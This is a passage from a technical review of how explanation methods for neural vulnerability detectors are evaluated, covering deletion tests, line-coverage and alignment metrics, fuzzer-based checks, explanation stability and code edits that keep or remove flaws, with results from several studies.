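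A small drop is harder to interpret. The explainer may have highlighted code that the detector didn't use, or the same evidence may have remained elsewhere, as with detector B, which needs only one of two suspicious numbers. Repeated evidence is probably common in source code, where a buffer's name appears on every line that uses it. Some researchers retrain the detector after the deletion to avoid unusual inputs, but this doesn't help because, as He and colleagues note, the new network can stay accurate by using weaker features that remain in the data.

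The score may also have been too close to its limit to change noticeably, a problem that *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports for deletion tests on deepfake detectors. If a detector's raw output is 12, converting it to a probability gives a score of 0.99999. Removing code that accounts for half of that output still leaves a score of 0.998. Measuring the raw output instead would show the drop from 12 to 6.

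Duplicated evidence is harder to correct for. Keeping only the highlighted code can reveal it, because one of the two copies is enough to keep the detector's score high. But this test also produces the least natural inputs, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, randomly chosen nodes scored high on it.

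## Comparison with the real flaw: labelled lines and program crashes

Deletion tests evaluate an explanation using the detector's own output. The alternative is to compare the highlighted code with evidence from outside the detector, either the lines a dataset labels as part of the flaw or the place where the program crashes. This comparison measures veracity, but researchers have used it to criticize explainers, detectors and datasets, often from similar results.

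### Coverage of triggering and fixing lines

Cheng and colleagues measure line coverage, the share of the labelled code that an explanation includes:

`LC = |E ∩ V| / |V|`

E is the set of tokens or nodes with the highest relevance, and V is the set on the labelled lines. The labelled lines can be either the triggering lines or the fixing lines, which gives two scores. In `save_record`, line 7 is the triggering line and lines 5 and 6 are the fixing lines. If an explainer for a graph detector highlights lines 5, 7 and 8, its triggering-line coverage is 100% and its fixing-line coverage is 50%. Highlighting the harmless line 8 doesn't lower either score, so coverage is only comparable between explanations of the same size.

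Their most striking result concerns GNNExplainer on the detector IVDetect. On SARD, its fidelity was between 74% and 92%, but it covered only 7% to 64% of the triggering lines and 18% to 66% of the fixing lines. The number of highlighted nodes probably accounts for much of that range. For a subset with two types of flaw, Cheng and colleagues give separate figures for each number of nodes:

| Nodes highlighted | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
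|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Triggering-line coverage | 3% | 39% | 61% | 68% |
| Fixing-line coverage | 16% | 45% | 63% | 69% |

Fidelity was highest where coverage was lowest. Removing the most relevant node almost always made the detector stop flagging the function, but that node was rarely on the triggering line. The 16% coverage of fixing lines is less poor than it looks, because one node can cover at most a third of the fixing lines in a function that has three. The 16% could therefore mean that the node was on a fixing line in about half of the functions.

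The other graph explainers did no better overall. Grad-CAM covered about 80% of the triggering lines for DeepWukong, but the other four explainers usually did worse than random selection. DeepLIFT had high fidelity on DeepWukong and ReVeal but covered fewer triggering lines than random selection on both. On Big-Vul, all five explainers covered fewer fixing lines than random selection for ReVeal and Devign.

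Low triggering-line coverage doesn't necessarily count against an explainer, because triggering lines also occur in patched code and the detector may not use them. By the same reasoning, fixing-line coverage should be high, but for the token detectors it was low too. These are the percentages of tokens on fixing lines that the top seven tokens covered:

| Explainer | TokenLSTM, SARD | SySeVR, SARD | VulDeePecker, SARD | TokenLSTM, Big-Vul | SySeVR, Big-Vul | VulDeePecker, Big-Vul |
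|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 23 | 24 | 28 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT | 22 | 25 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| LIME | 17 | 21 | 23 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| LRP | 17 | 18 | 23 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 17 | 19 | 23 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Random tokens | 11 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Highest possible | 85 | 86 | 83 | 30 | 28 | 23 |

SHAP ranks first in five of the six columns. LIME never ranks first, although it led most of the deletion tests on the same detectors. On Big-Vul, LRP and gradient times input are no better than random.

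Token coverage can also be low for an excellent explanation. Lines 5 and 6 of `save_record` contain 17 tokens. Suppose a detector bases its verdict on the two 50s in those lines, and a faithful explainer ranks them first, followed by five tokens from elsewhere. Its coverage is 2/17, or 12%. Seven tokens chosen at random from the function's 59 would also cover 12% on average. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to calculate coverage for token explanations is an open question.

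### Two patched lines that five explainers missed

Cheng and colleagues also describe two flaws that ReVeal detected in real programs, both listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In CVE-2017-12898, the network tool tcpdump checks whether data is present in a captured packet before reading it, but line 13 of the function `parserep` passes a length of 0 to the check. The patch replaces this check with one that takes no length. In CVE-2018-16842, line 26 of the function `voutf` in the download tool curl subtracts `cut` from a remaining length when it should subtract `cut + 1`.

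None of the five graph explainers marked the patched line in either function. They also highlighted different code from one another, which suggests that the explainers are at least partly at fault. But both patches change only a small detail within one line, and ReVeal may have flagged the functions without using that detail. In that case, an explainer would be right to leave the line out.

### Detection Alignment

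Line coverage uses only the top few tokens or nodes. Pintore and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025, Detection Alignment, that uses the relevance of every line. They rescale the line scores to between 0 and 1 and compare them with the labels:

`DA = Σ_l min(r_l, g_l) / Σ_l max(r_l, g_l)`

Here r_l is the relevance of line l, and g_l is 1 if the line is labelled and 0 if not. The alignment is a fuzzy version of the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap of two sets by their union. Suppose an explainer gives line 7 of `save_record` a score of 1, line 5 a score of 0.6, line 6 a score of 0.2 and the other seven lines 0.1 each, and the labels mark lines 5 and 6. The numerator is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The denominator is 2 for the labelled lines plus 1.7 for the others, so the alignment is 0.8/3.7, or 0.22.

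Pintore and colleagues trained three transformers, CodeBERT, LineVul and a small version of CodeT5, on Big-Vul, Devign and PrimeVul. They tested all of them on Big-Vul, where they could extract line labels. (LineVul failed to learn anything useful from PrimeVul, so they give no scores for it.)

| Training data | Detector | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
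|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Big-Vul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Big-Vul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
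| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.0107 | 0.0062 |

No detector scores above 0.14 out of a possible 1. Pintore and colleagues conclude that the detectors' predictions depend mostly on harmless lines, even when the F1 score is above 0.9.

They don't report a random baseline, but we can estimate one. In a 40-line function with three labelled lines, giving every line the maximum relevance yields an alignment of 0.075, and random scores between 0 and 1 yield about 0.07. Most scores in the table are not far above these values, so the relevance is only weakly concentrated on the labelled lines.

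The three detectors trained on Devign had F1 scores of 0.10 to 0.13 on this test set, where calling every function vulnerable would score 0.11. They had therefore learned almost nothing about which Big-Vul functions are vulnerable, yet their alignment was about as high as that of detectors with an F1 score above 0.9. Either the good detectors use evidence that has little to do with the labelled lines, or the alignment measure depends little on what evidence a detector uses.

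The measure also penalizes explanations that spread relevance over many lines. In one example, the labels mark line 14 of the function `path_name`, where `strcpy` can overflow a buffer. CodeBERT's attention was mostly on lines 1, 15, 17, 18 and 19, and the alignment was 0.3538/8.3921, or 0.042. If line 14 had received the maximum relevance of 1 and the other scores had stayed the same, the alignment would still have been only 0.12, even though a programmer reading the lines in order of relevance would have started with line 14 or a line tied with it.

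Line 18 of the same function calls `memcpy`. Pintore and colleagues suspect that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities, because `memcpy` occurs in 766 of the 10,018 vulnerable functions in the Devign training data, while `strcpy` occurs in 36. But `memcpy` may be just as common in the safe functions, in which case it would not help the detector separate the two classes.

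A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0, and labelled lines beyond the 512-token limit can't receive any relevance. Both lower the average regardless of how good the explanations are. But missed functions don't fully account for the tiny PrimeVul scores. An F1 score of 0.17 means that CodeBERT detected at least 9% of the vulnerable functions. If those had a typical alignment of 0.12, the average would be about 0.011, more than 200 times the reported value for first-layer attention. Without an explanation for this gap, the PrimeVul rows are weak evidence of which code those detectors rely on.

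### Patches as line labels

Big-Vul's line labels show where a patch changed the code, which may not be where the flaw is. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, examined 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions and found that 32.6% of the fixes only add code. The usual labelling method leaves about 27% of the functions with no labelled lines. In another 6% it labels the wrong lines, for instance when a patch puts an existing statement inside a new `if` and changes its indentation. The problem is greatest for common types of flaw. Fixes that only add code account for 40% of the functions with null-pointer errors and 42% of those with memory leaks.

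If a function has no labelled lines, Detection Alignment is 0 however good the explanation, and line coverage would require dividing by zero. Any such functions among the 1,055 that Pintore and colleagues tested would have lowered their averages. For Big-Vul, Cheng and colleagues followed IVDetect in also labelling lines connected to the changes by data or control dependence. This fills many of the gaps but can also label harmless lines.

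Ouchebara and Dupont instead link the added code to the existing statement it protects. For example, the patch for CVE-2017-6435 adds a null-pointer check, and their VulSpot dataset labels the `memcpy` that uses the unchecked pointer. This method assigns a location to 99.3% of the functions that had none, but some of these locations may be wrong. For 28% of these functions the best available link is only a shared name, and for 8% it is only the position of the added code. Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet checked the linking rules by hand.

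The triggering line can even be in a different function from the patch. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* cites research that found this for about a quarter of the flaws studied. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (2024) gives two examples. In CVE-2017-13000, an out-of-bounds read, the patched function indirectly calls the one with the triggering line. In CVE-2018-10878, an out-of-bounds write, the function with the triggering line calls the patched one. A detector that reads only the patched function never receives the triggering line, so no explainer can highlight it.

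### Functions labelled vulnerable without a flaw

Many of the functions that Big-Vul labels vulnerable contain no flaw to compare an explanation with. Estimates of the share of correct labels depend on the criterion. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) counted a label as correct if the code was functionally relevant to the reported vulnerability, and found that 54% were correct. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* required the function to be the source of the vulnerability and found that 39 of 100 sampled functions qualified. The 25% mentioned earlier comes from *DiverseVul* (2023), which also excluded flaws spread over several functions.

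All three estimates come from people reading code. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested the labels by running the programs. AI agents rebuilt the historical versions, searched for an input that triggers the suspected defect, and ran it on both the vulnerable and the fixed version. Of all 10,900 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, the agents confirmed a defect in 40.5%, rejected the label for 43.4% and reached no decision on the rest. In PrimeVul, for which Ding and colleagues used stricter labelling rules, the agents confirmed 92.2%. Zhang and Chen also reviewed 581 decisions without knowing the agents' conclusions, and supported at least 90% in every group.

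One of their examples is a fix to the compression library zstd. The commit changed four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four vulnerable. Only one wrote past the end of a buffer. The changes to the other three just added debugging messages.

If the rejected labels are wrong, an explainer that always marked the real flaw could match Big-Vul's labels in at most 57% of functions, apart from chance matches. The limit may be lower, because Zhang and Chen count a function as confirmed even when the defect they found is not the one in the CVE entry. In those functions, the patched lines could belong to a different flaw or to none.

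Label errors can also raise the scores. If a detector has learned to recognize code that programmers often edit, such as length calculations, a faithful explanation would highlight that code and often match the patch, even when the function has no flaw.

Even with correct labels, the highlighted lines of a single function can show at most part of why the code is vulnerable. All 151 functions that *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* judged truly vulnerable were vulnerable only because of something outside the function, usually the arguments it receives or the behaviour of a function it calls.

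### Steering a fuzzer to the highlighted lines

A crash shows where a flaw takes effect without anyone having to label a line. Ganz and colleagues used this in 2023, two years after their deletion tests on graph detectors. They worked with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and records which ones make it crash. A directed fuzzer prefers inputs that bring the program closer to chosen lines. The method has three steps:

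1. The detector flags a function and the explainer ranks its lines.
2. The directed fuzzer AFLGo receives the ten highest-ranked lines as targets and runs for an hour.
3. A debugger replays each crash with a breakpoint on every highlighted line and records which breakpoints the program reaches.

Ganz and colleagues applied this to old versions of three libraries with known flaws: 65 versions of Libxml2, 69 of the Flash library Libming and 8 of the image library Giflib. They compiled the programs with a sanitizer, which stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. They tested four explainers on Devign and ReVeal, along with the built-in line rankings of LineVul and VulDeeLocator. As a baseline, they used random lines from functions known to contain bugs.

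They defined three measures:

- Crashes per path is the number of distinct crashes divided by the number of distinct routes through the program that the fuzzer has found. Counting crashes alone would favour scattered targets, because these make the fuzzer explore more of the program.
- Breakpoint hits are the share of highlighted lines that run during a replayed crash.
- Crash distance is how much of the program runs between a highlighted line and the crash. The definition counts statements, but the published results are in seconds.

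### The example of CVE-2016-1834

The Libxml2 flaw mentioned at the start, CVE-2016-1834, shows how these measures differ from a deletion test. The counter in `xmlStrlen` overflows in line 6, and line 8 returns the negative length. The function `xmlStrncat` stores it in line 23, reserves the memory in line 26 and writes past the end in line 31. The methods highlighted quite different lines:

| Method | Lines |
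|---|---|
| SmoothGrad on ReVeal | 6, 8 |
| Grad-CAM on ReVeal | 23, 32 |
| GNNExplainer on ReVeal | 26 |
| LineVul | 14, 23, 31 |
| Flawfinder | 31 |

ReVeal stopped flagging the code when lines 6 and 8 were removed, but not when line 26 was removed, so SmoothGrad does better on a deletion test. Ganz and colleagues argue that GNNExplainer would do better when judged by the fuzzer's results, since line 26 runs shortly before the crash. Both assessments can be right, because ReVeal seems to have relied on something in `xmlStrlen`, while line 26 is a good place for a programmer to start looking.

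Grad-CAM marks line 32, which is clearly wrong by the fuzzer's standard because the program has already crashed in line 31. Ganz and colleagues also call line 8 a false positive, which seems harsh, since that line passes the negative length to the caller. Flawfinder, which uses no neural network, marks exactly the line that crashes, but its warning that nothing checks `len` does not identify the cause of this overflow.

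The fuzzer's preference in this example is a prediction. Ganz and colleagues list reproduction times for seven flaws, and CVE-2016-1834 is not among them. An `int` usually has 32 bits, so the counter overflows only on a string of more than two billion characters. For six of the seven flaws, a fuzzer that targeted SmoothGrad's lines from Devign was about two to five times faster than an ordinary fuzzer without targets. For the seventh, it took three and a half hours, while the ordinary fuzzer had not found the flaw after 24 hours. But the ordinary fuzzer also had no information about which function to aim for, so a fairer comparison would give it random lines from the same function.

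### Results of the fuzzing study

| Source of the lines | Breakpoint hits | Crash distance (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.5% | 0.094 |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 |
| LineVul | 10.0% | 0.084 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.3% | 0.097 |
| Random lines | 8.2% | 0.124 |

Every method beat the random baseline on both measures, but mostly by a small margin. Even for GNNExplainer, only about 1.5 of the ten highlighted lines ran during a crash.

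Ganz and colleagues conclude that explainers designed for graphs highlight vulnerabilities best. The table supports this for GNNExplainer but hardly for PGExplainer, another graph explainer, which did slightly worse than SmoothGrad on both measures. Crashes per path also depended on the detector. Ganz and colleagues fitted a curve to show how quickly this measure rose during the hour. On Libxml2, GNNExplainer's curve was the steepest of all when it explained Devign (0.48), but flatter than the curve for random lines (0.25) when it explained ReVeal (0.21).

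A breakpoint hit is also weak evidence that a line matters. In `save_record`, everything up to line 7 has run by the time the sanitizer stops the program, whether or not it is related to the overflow. Crash distance favours lines close to the triggering line, but a fixing line can be much further away.

Many flaws never cause a crash. Ganz and colleagues list command injection, faulty access control and faulty privilege management among the types that learned detectors can find but fuzzers cannot. With such flaws, the program usually keeps running while it does something it should not. Other types, such as integer overflows, race conditions between threads and memory leaks, each require a special sanitizer, and the study used only the one for memory access. A fuzzer can also fail to reach the flawed code in the time available, and a good explanation then gets no credit.

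### Three causes of a mismatch

If the highlighted lines don't match the flaw, the explainer may have misrepresented the detector, the detector may have relied on other code, or the label may be wrong. Researchers tend to assume the cause that suits their question. Pintore and colleagues attribute low alignment to detectors that rely on spurious correlations. Ganz and colleagues rank explainers by how close the highlighted lines are to where the program crashes. Zhang and Chen show that wrong labels could account for a large share of the mismatches on Big-Vul.

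A simple calculation shows why these scores can't separate the first two causes, even with perfect labels. Let p be the share of functions in which the detector uses the flawed lines, q the share of explanations that are faithful, and c the chance that an unfaithful explanation highlights the flaw anyway. If these are independent, the share of explanations that match the flaw is

`m = pq + (1 − q)c`

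Suppose c is 0.1 and 30% of the explanations match. The explainer could be perfectly faithful (q = 1) to a detector that uses the flaw in only 30% of functions, which would be a reason to replace the detector. Or the detector could always use the flaw (p = 1) while only 22% of the explanations are faithful, which would be a reason to replace the explainer.

Comparing several explainers on the same detector doesn't solve this problem, though it is the safer approach when measuring fidelity. The text search from the first section ignores the detector, so its q is 0. If it finds the flaw in 60% of functions, it beats a perfectly faithful explainer of the first detector by 30 percentage points, and anyone choosing between them by coverage would choose the text search.

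Pintore and colleagues suggest using separate tests to select a good explainer before measuring alignment. They also tried four kinds of relevance score, and alignment was low with all of them, so one faulty explainer is unlikely to be the whole cause. But the explainers could share a weakness, and all four results depend on the same patch labels.

A good match isn't conclusive either. *SBVUL* (2026) points out that a detector that names the right vulnerable statement hasn't necessarily found the flaw for the right reason.

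To decide between the causes, researchers need to know how the detector's score depends on the code, which neither labels nor crashes show. Suppose the label for `save_record` is correct and an explainer gives lines 5 and 6 no relevance. If the patched version gets nearly the same score as the vulnerable one, the explainer may well be right. If the patched version scores much lower, the explainer has missed evidence that the detector uses.

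## Agreement and stability of explanations

Researchers can also compare explanations with each other, which requires neither labels nor crashes. They can apply different explainers to the same prediction, run one explainer several times, or explain the prediction again after a small code edit that doesn't change the detector's verdict. Large differences are a reason for suspicion, but they don't always mean that an explanation is unfaithful.

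### Positive, negative and no relevance for one call

In He and colleagues' `wcscpy` example (see the section on token explainers), plain gradients gave the risky call a positive score, integrated gradients a negative score, and LIME a score near zero.

It seems that at most one of these can be right, but the three methods measure different things. Consider an invented detector, E, that reads only two tokens, `wcscpy` and a small buffer size. As before, let a and b be the fractions of the two tokens' vectors that are present:

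`E = 0.5 + 0.4b − 0.4a(1 − b) + 0.4(a² − a)`

If the small size is present, the score is 0.9 with or without the call. If the small size is absent, the call lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, perhaps because most such copies in the training data were safe. The last term is zero when the call is fully present or fully absent, so it affects only fractional inputs, which no real program produces.

| Method | What it measures | Relevance of `wcscpy` |
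|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | effect of slightly lengthening the call's vector | +0.4 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | the call's share of the change from 0.5 (neither token) to 0.9 (both) | −0.2 |
| LIME with only the closest variants | effect of deleting the call alone | 0 |

All three results are correct for detector E. Disagreement between two explainers proves that at least one is wrong only if both estimate the same quantity, such as Shapley values with the same rule for removing tokens. The `wcscpy` example therefore can't show whether any of the three methods is unfaithful. It does show that a programmer needs to know what a score measures before acting on its sign.

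### How much explainers overlap

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the top k features that two explainers have in common:

`IS = |T_1 ∩ T_2| / k`

In a comparison of the top ten tokens for VulDeePecker, all six explainers selected different sets. Some overlap is expected by chance, since two random sets of ten from a 50-token slice share two tokens on average. The explainers also disagreed about the sign of a token's relevance. In a slice that calls `strcpy`, LRP gave two variables positive relevance and LIME gave the same two negative relevance. Different methods also highlighted different lines for CVE-2016-1834.

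Agreement isn't strong evidence of faithfulness either, because many explainers are closely related. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline would all give identical scores for a detector that only added up weighted inputs. Agreement among these three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between, say, LRP and LIME. Explainers can also agree because they share a fault, which may be why several favoured the root nodes of ReVeal's graphs.

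Two explainers can disagree and still do equally well on a deletion test. In a text example from He and colleagues, plain gradients and integrated gradients highlighted very different words, but removing either selection lowered the score by almost the same amount. Random deletion lowered the score even further in this example, so although both methods may have found words that the network needed, the test can't confirm it.

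### One explainer, several runs

If an explainer gives different results for the same code and the same detector, the difference must come from the explainer. Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP are fixed calculations, so they always give the same result. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA use random variants of the input, so their results can vary between runs. Warnecke and colleagues ran each explainer three times on VulDeePecker's slices and measured how much the ten highest-ranked features overlapped between runs. The table shows these overlaps beside the deletion results from the same study, where a smaller area is better.

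| Explainer | Overlap between runs | Area in the deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.45 | 0.571 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.574 |
| LRP | 1 | 0.625 |
| LEMNA | 0.42 | 0.764 |
| Plain gradients | 1 | 0.856 |
| SHAP | 0.44 | 0.869 |

Repeatability was barely related to deletion results here. More than half of LIME's top ten tokens changed from one run to the next, yet it did as well as integrated gradients in the deletion test. Plain gradients gave the same result on every run and came second to last. LIME probably has an advantage in deletion tests, but there may be another reason it did well. The four or five tokens it kept finding may have caused most of the drop in the score, while the others had little effect and changed by chance.

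The overlap should depend on the number of random variants. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 for LIME and LEMNA, or ten per token for a 50-token slice. On an Android malware detector whose inputs had up to 520,000 features, the top 50 features overlapped by at most 4% for all three random methods. A 500-token function would get only one variant per token, so LIME's explanations of real functions are probably less repeatable than those of VulDeePecker's short slices. Quadrupling the number of variants should roughly halve the sampling error but would require four times as many predictions.

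Whether such variation is an error depends on what the explainer is meant to find. Each token has only one Shapley value for a given detector and removal rule, so if two runs of SHAP give different values, at least one is wrong. GNNExplainer looks for a small sufficient subgraph, and there may be several. Detector D from the section on code graphs needs only one of two edges, so one run may return the edge from line 5 and the next the edge from line 2, and both are correct. Repeating the search is then useful because it can find both edges. If each run is equally likely to return either edge, five runs have a 94% chance of finding both.

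To measure run-to-run variation on graph detectors, Ganz and colleagues ran each explainer five times and calculated the standard deviation of its deletion result and of its sparsity, a measure of how few nodes receive substantial relevance. PGExplainer varied most. Its sparsity on the Java detector was 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so it concentrated on few nodes in some runs and spread relevance widely in others. On Devign and ReVeal, the standard deviation was 0.01 or less.

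These small values don't show that PGExplainer highlighted the same nodes each time. The random baseline got new relevance scores in every run, yet the standard deviation of its sparsity was 0.000 on all three detectors. So an explainer can pick entirely different nodes in each run and still look stable by this measure. The top-ten overlap would show whether the nodes changed.

### Explanations after edges disappear

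For changes to the input, Ganz and colleagues did compare the highlighted nodes directly. They removed each edge of a code graph with a probability between 0.5% and 75%, explained the prediction again, and counted how many of the top 10% of nodes remained the same. They report the area under the resulting curve:

| Relevance from | Devign | ReVeal | Java detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
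| GNNExplainer | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CAM | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| PGExplainer | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Random scores | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The highest possible value is probably about 0.75, not 1, because two random selections of 10% of the nodes share a tenth of their members on average, and over this range of probabilities that gives the area of 0.07 in the last row. On that scale, integrated gradients kept about 95% of its top nodes on average, even though the test removed up to three quarters of the edges.

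Ganz and colleagues call integrated gradients by far the best method on this criterion. Its stability was the same on all three detectors, but its deletion results ranged from the best of all twelve explainers on Devign to worse than random on ReVeal. Eight explainers, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, scored 0.71 for stability on ReVeal but did worse than random relevance in the deletion test. CAM was the least stable explainer on ReVeal but did best in the deletion test. The deletion results on ReVeal are hard to interpret, but they do not support the idea that stable explanations are more faithful.

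An explainer that always highlights the first three lines of a function would have perfect overlap in every run and after almost any edit, without using the detector at all. One that ranks nodes by their position in the graph would behave almost the same way. The preference for root nodes suggests that some of the explainers did something similar, although a single root can't account for the whole top 10%, about 33 nodes in a typical ReVeal graph.

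GNN-LRP's low scores on the other two detectors may be a sign that its explanations are faithful. It assigns relevance to walks along edges, so if a detector relies on an edge, a faithful explanation has to change when that edge is removed. Ganz and colleagues suggest that Devign and the Java detector may rely more on edges than ReVeal does. Their measure also includes cases in which removing edges changed the verdict, where the explanation needs to change too.

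### Small changes that keep the verdict

A stricter test edits the code, for example by renaming a variable, and compares explanations only when the verdict stays the same. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that token-level relevance often fluctuates under such edits. The paper instead explains predictions by clusters of related tokens, and the overlap between clusters before and after renaming averaged about 67%.

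For graphs, researchers have also searched for a few edges to add or remove that change the explanation as much as possible without changing the verdict. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) found that changing two edges could replace 70% of the edges in an explanation. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025) designed changes to mislead PGExplainer, and the same changes also affected GNNExplainer, Grad-CAM and SubgraphX. They conclude that such explanations can't be trusted.

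This conclusion rests on their assumption that a small change that leaves the verdict the same very likely preserves the essence of what the model does. Detector D is a counterexample. If the explanation is the edge from line 5 and a change removes that edge, the score stays at 0.9 because of the edge from line 2. The new explanation does not overlap with the old one, but both are faithful.

That defence is weaker for larger explanations. If an explanation has ten edges, removing two edges from the graph can delete at most two of them. If seven are replaced, either the removal also changed how the detector uses the remaining edges, or the explainer was too sensitive to the removal. A 70% change is therefore a good reason to distrust the explainer, but not proof that it is wrong.

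When an edit to the code changes an explanation, a researcher has to check whether it also changed the detector's behaviour. Suppose renaming a variable leaves the detector's score at 0.9 but moves the top rank from `memcpy` to a bracket. If deleting `memcpy` lowers the score by 0.6 both before and after the renaming, the change in ranking is unjustified. If the drop shrinks from 0.6 to 0.05, the detector now depends less on that call, and the explanation should reflect this.

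It is unclear how far the results for graphs apply to vulnerability detectors. An attacker can't add arbitrary edges to a code graph, because the graph has to come from a program that still works. Warnecke and colleagues expected that applying existing attacks directly to VulDeePecker would probably produce broken code.

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) presents a method that divides the graph into parts and combines the results by voting, for both the verdict and the explanation. If an attacker changes no more than a certain number of edges, the verdict is guaranteed to stay correct and the explanation to stay close to the original. The guarantee limits only how far the explanation can move, so an explanation that was unfaithful at the start could remain so. It also applies to the voting classifier, which a developer would have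 to use in place of the original detector.

### Robust training and retrained detectors

Explanations may also be unstable because of the detector. *SliceLocator* (2024) notes that earlier studies often found graph explainers lacking in effectiveness, stability and robustness, and attributes this partly to detectors that overfit the differences between vulnerable and safe samples. It also criticizes explainers for relying too much on the model and too little on the semantics of vulnerabilities. This criticism is fair if the aim is to locate flaws, but a faithful explainer should rely on the model even when the model has learned the wrong thing.

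If fragile detectors are the problem, robust training should help. Cao and colleagues' robust training in Coca brought explanations closer to the annotated statements, but this result measures veracity, not stability.

Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks*, did measure stability, though not on code. They tested six graph networks on five datasets, with defences applied before or during training, and explained the predictions mainly with GNNExplainer. Most defences improved the explanations, some less than others. Their stability measure adds a little noise to each graph and averages the distance between the old and new masks:

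`Stability = (1/n) Σ_i ‖M(G_i) − M(G_i with noise)‖`

A lower distance means a more stable explanation, but the distance also depends on the size of the mask weights. Two edges that swap weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a distance of 0.85, while two that swap weights of 0.08 and 0.02 give only 0.085, although the ranking reverses in both cases. A defence that only shrank all the weights would therefore seem to make explanations more stable. Measuring the overlap of the top k edges would avoid this problem.

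Training can also change an explanation without changing many verdicts. Warnecke and colleagues trained three new networks to imitate each of two malware detectors and explained all of them with LRP, which involves no randomness. For an Android detector, the copies shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original and about 85% with each other. For a detector of malicious PDF files, the overlap was only about 55%. These differences may not be errors in LRP, because networks that give similar verdicts can rely on different features. If a vulnerability detector's explanations change after retraining, the new explanations may therefore be as faithful to the new network as the old ones were to the old network.

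## Experiments that change the code or the detector's training

A researcher who changes only one thing, as in the comparison between `save_record` and its patched version, knows what the detector could be reacting to. Such edits also leave the code valid, so the detector is less likely to be reacting to broken input than in a deletion test.

Most published experiments that change the code or the detector's training record only the detector's predictions. These results still help in judging explanations because they limit what a faithful explanation could highlight.

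### Edits that keep the flaw and edits that remove it

Das and colleagues distinguish feature-preserving edits, which change the code but leave the flaw in place, from feature-eliminating edits, which remove the flaw. `save_record` reserves 50 bytes and copies 100. Reserving 49 bytes or copying 101 preserves the overflow, while reserving 100 or copying only 50 eliminates it. A detector that recognizes the overflow should still flag the code after either of the first two edits, but not after either of the other two.

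Their tool, VIPer, finds code to edit by applying rules to the code property graph. For this type of flaw, it looks for a call that writes more bytes than the buffer's allocation provides. Das and colleagues trained five detectors on SARD and tested them on ten types of flaw. These are the averages of their results over the types:

| Detector | Verdicts changed when the flaw remained (ideally 0%) | Verdicts changed when the flaw was gone (ideally 100%) |
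|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 1% | 28% |
| ReVeal | 1% | 10% |
| DeepDFA | 2% | 11% |
| LineVul | 0% | 0% |
| SySeVR | 6% | 30% |

(DeepDFA is a graph detector that takes only data flow as input.) Overall, about 2% of the preserving edits changed the verdict, and about 84% of the eliminating edits left it at "vulnerable".

The first figure means little without the second, although Das and colleagues take it as a sign of reasonable robustness. A detector that ignored all numbers would also keep its verdict when 50 becomes 49, and so would one that called everything vulnerable. LineVul's results on these samples match what that last detector would produce. SySeVR had the reverse problem on double frees. It changed its verdict for 92% of the edits that removed the vulnerability but also for 36% of those that kept it, so it was partly reacting to any edit at all.

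For LineVul trained on SARD, an explanation that attributes the alarm mainly to the buffer size is therefore suspect. It could still be right, because the score could have fallen from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the verdict.

### New patches for old flaws

Cheng and colleagues tested something similar with patches written by hand. From each of their six SARD subsets, they chose 100 vulnerable samples that the detectors had caught and repaired them in ways the dataset doesn't use. If the original patch enlarged the destination buffer, for example, the new one might shrink the source or copy fewer bytes. The new patches used only tokens that already occurred in SARD, so unfamiliar tokens can't explain the results.

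The seven detectors classified 10% to 32% of the new patches correctly and were 55 to 87 percentage points more accurate on the original patches. They had classified all the samples as vulnerable before the repair, so a detector that ignored the repair would have scored 0%. The average of 18% is close to the 16% of eliminating edits that changed the verdict in the study by Das and colleagues.

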